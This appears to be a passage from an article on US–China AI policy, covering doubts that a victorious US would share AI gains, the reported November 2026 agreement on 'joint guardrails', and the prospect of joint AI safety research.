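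Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States would make the offer. The Trump administration has said it seeks global dominance in AI and, in their view, has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims. A government that had just won might see no need to share anything.

The US and China have started talks on AI even though neither has a decisive lead. On November 20, 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs recounts. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's account gives little more detail, and no limits on training runs or clusters have been announced yet. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if broader agreements fail,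 because each country would benefit from the research if the other built superintelligence first.
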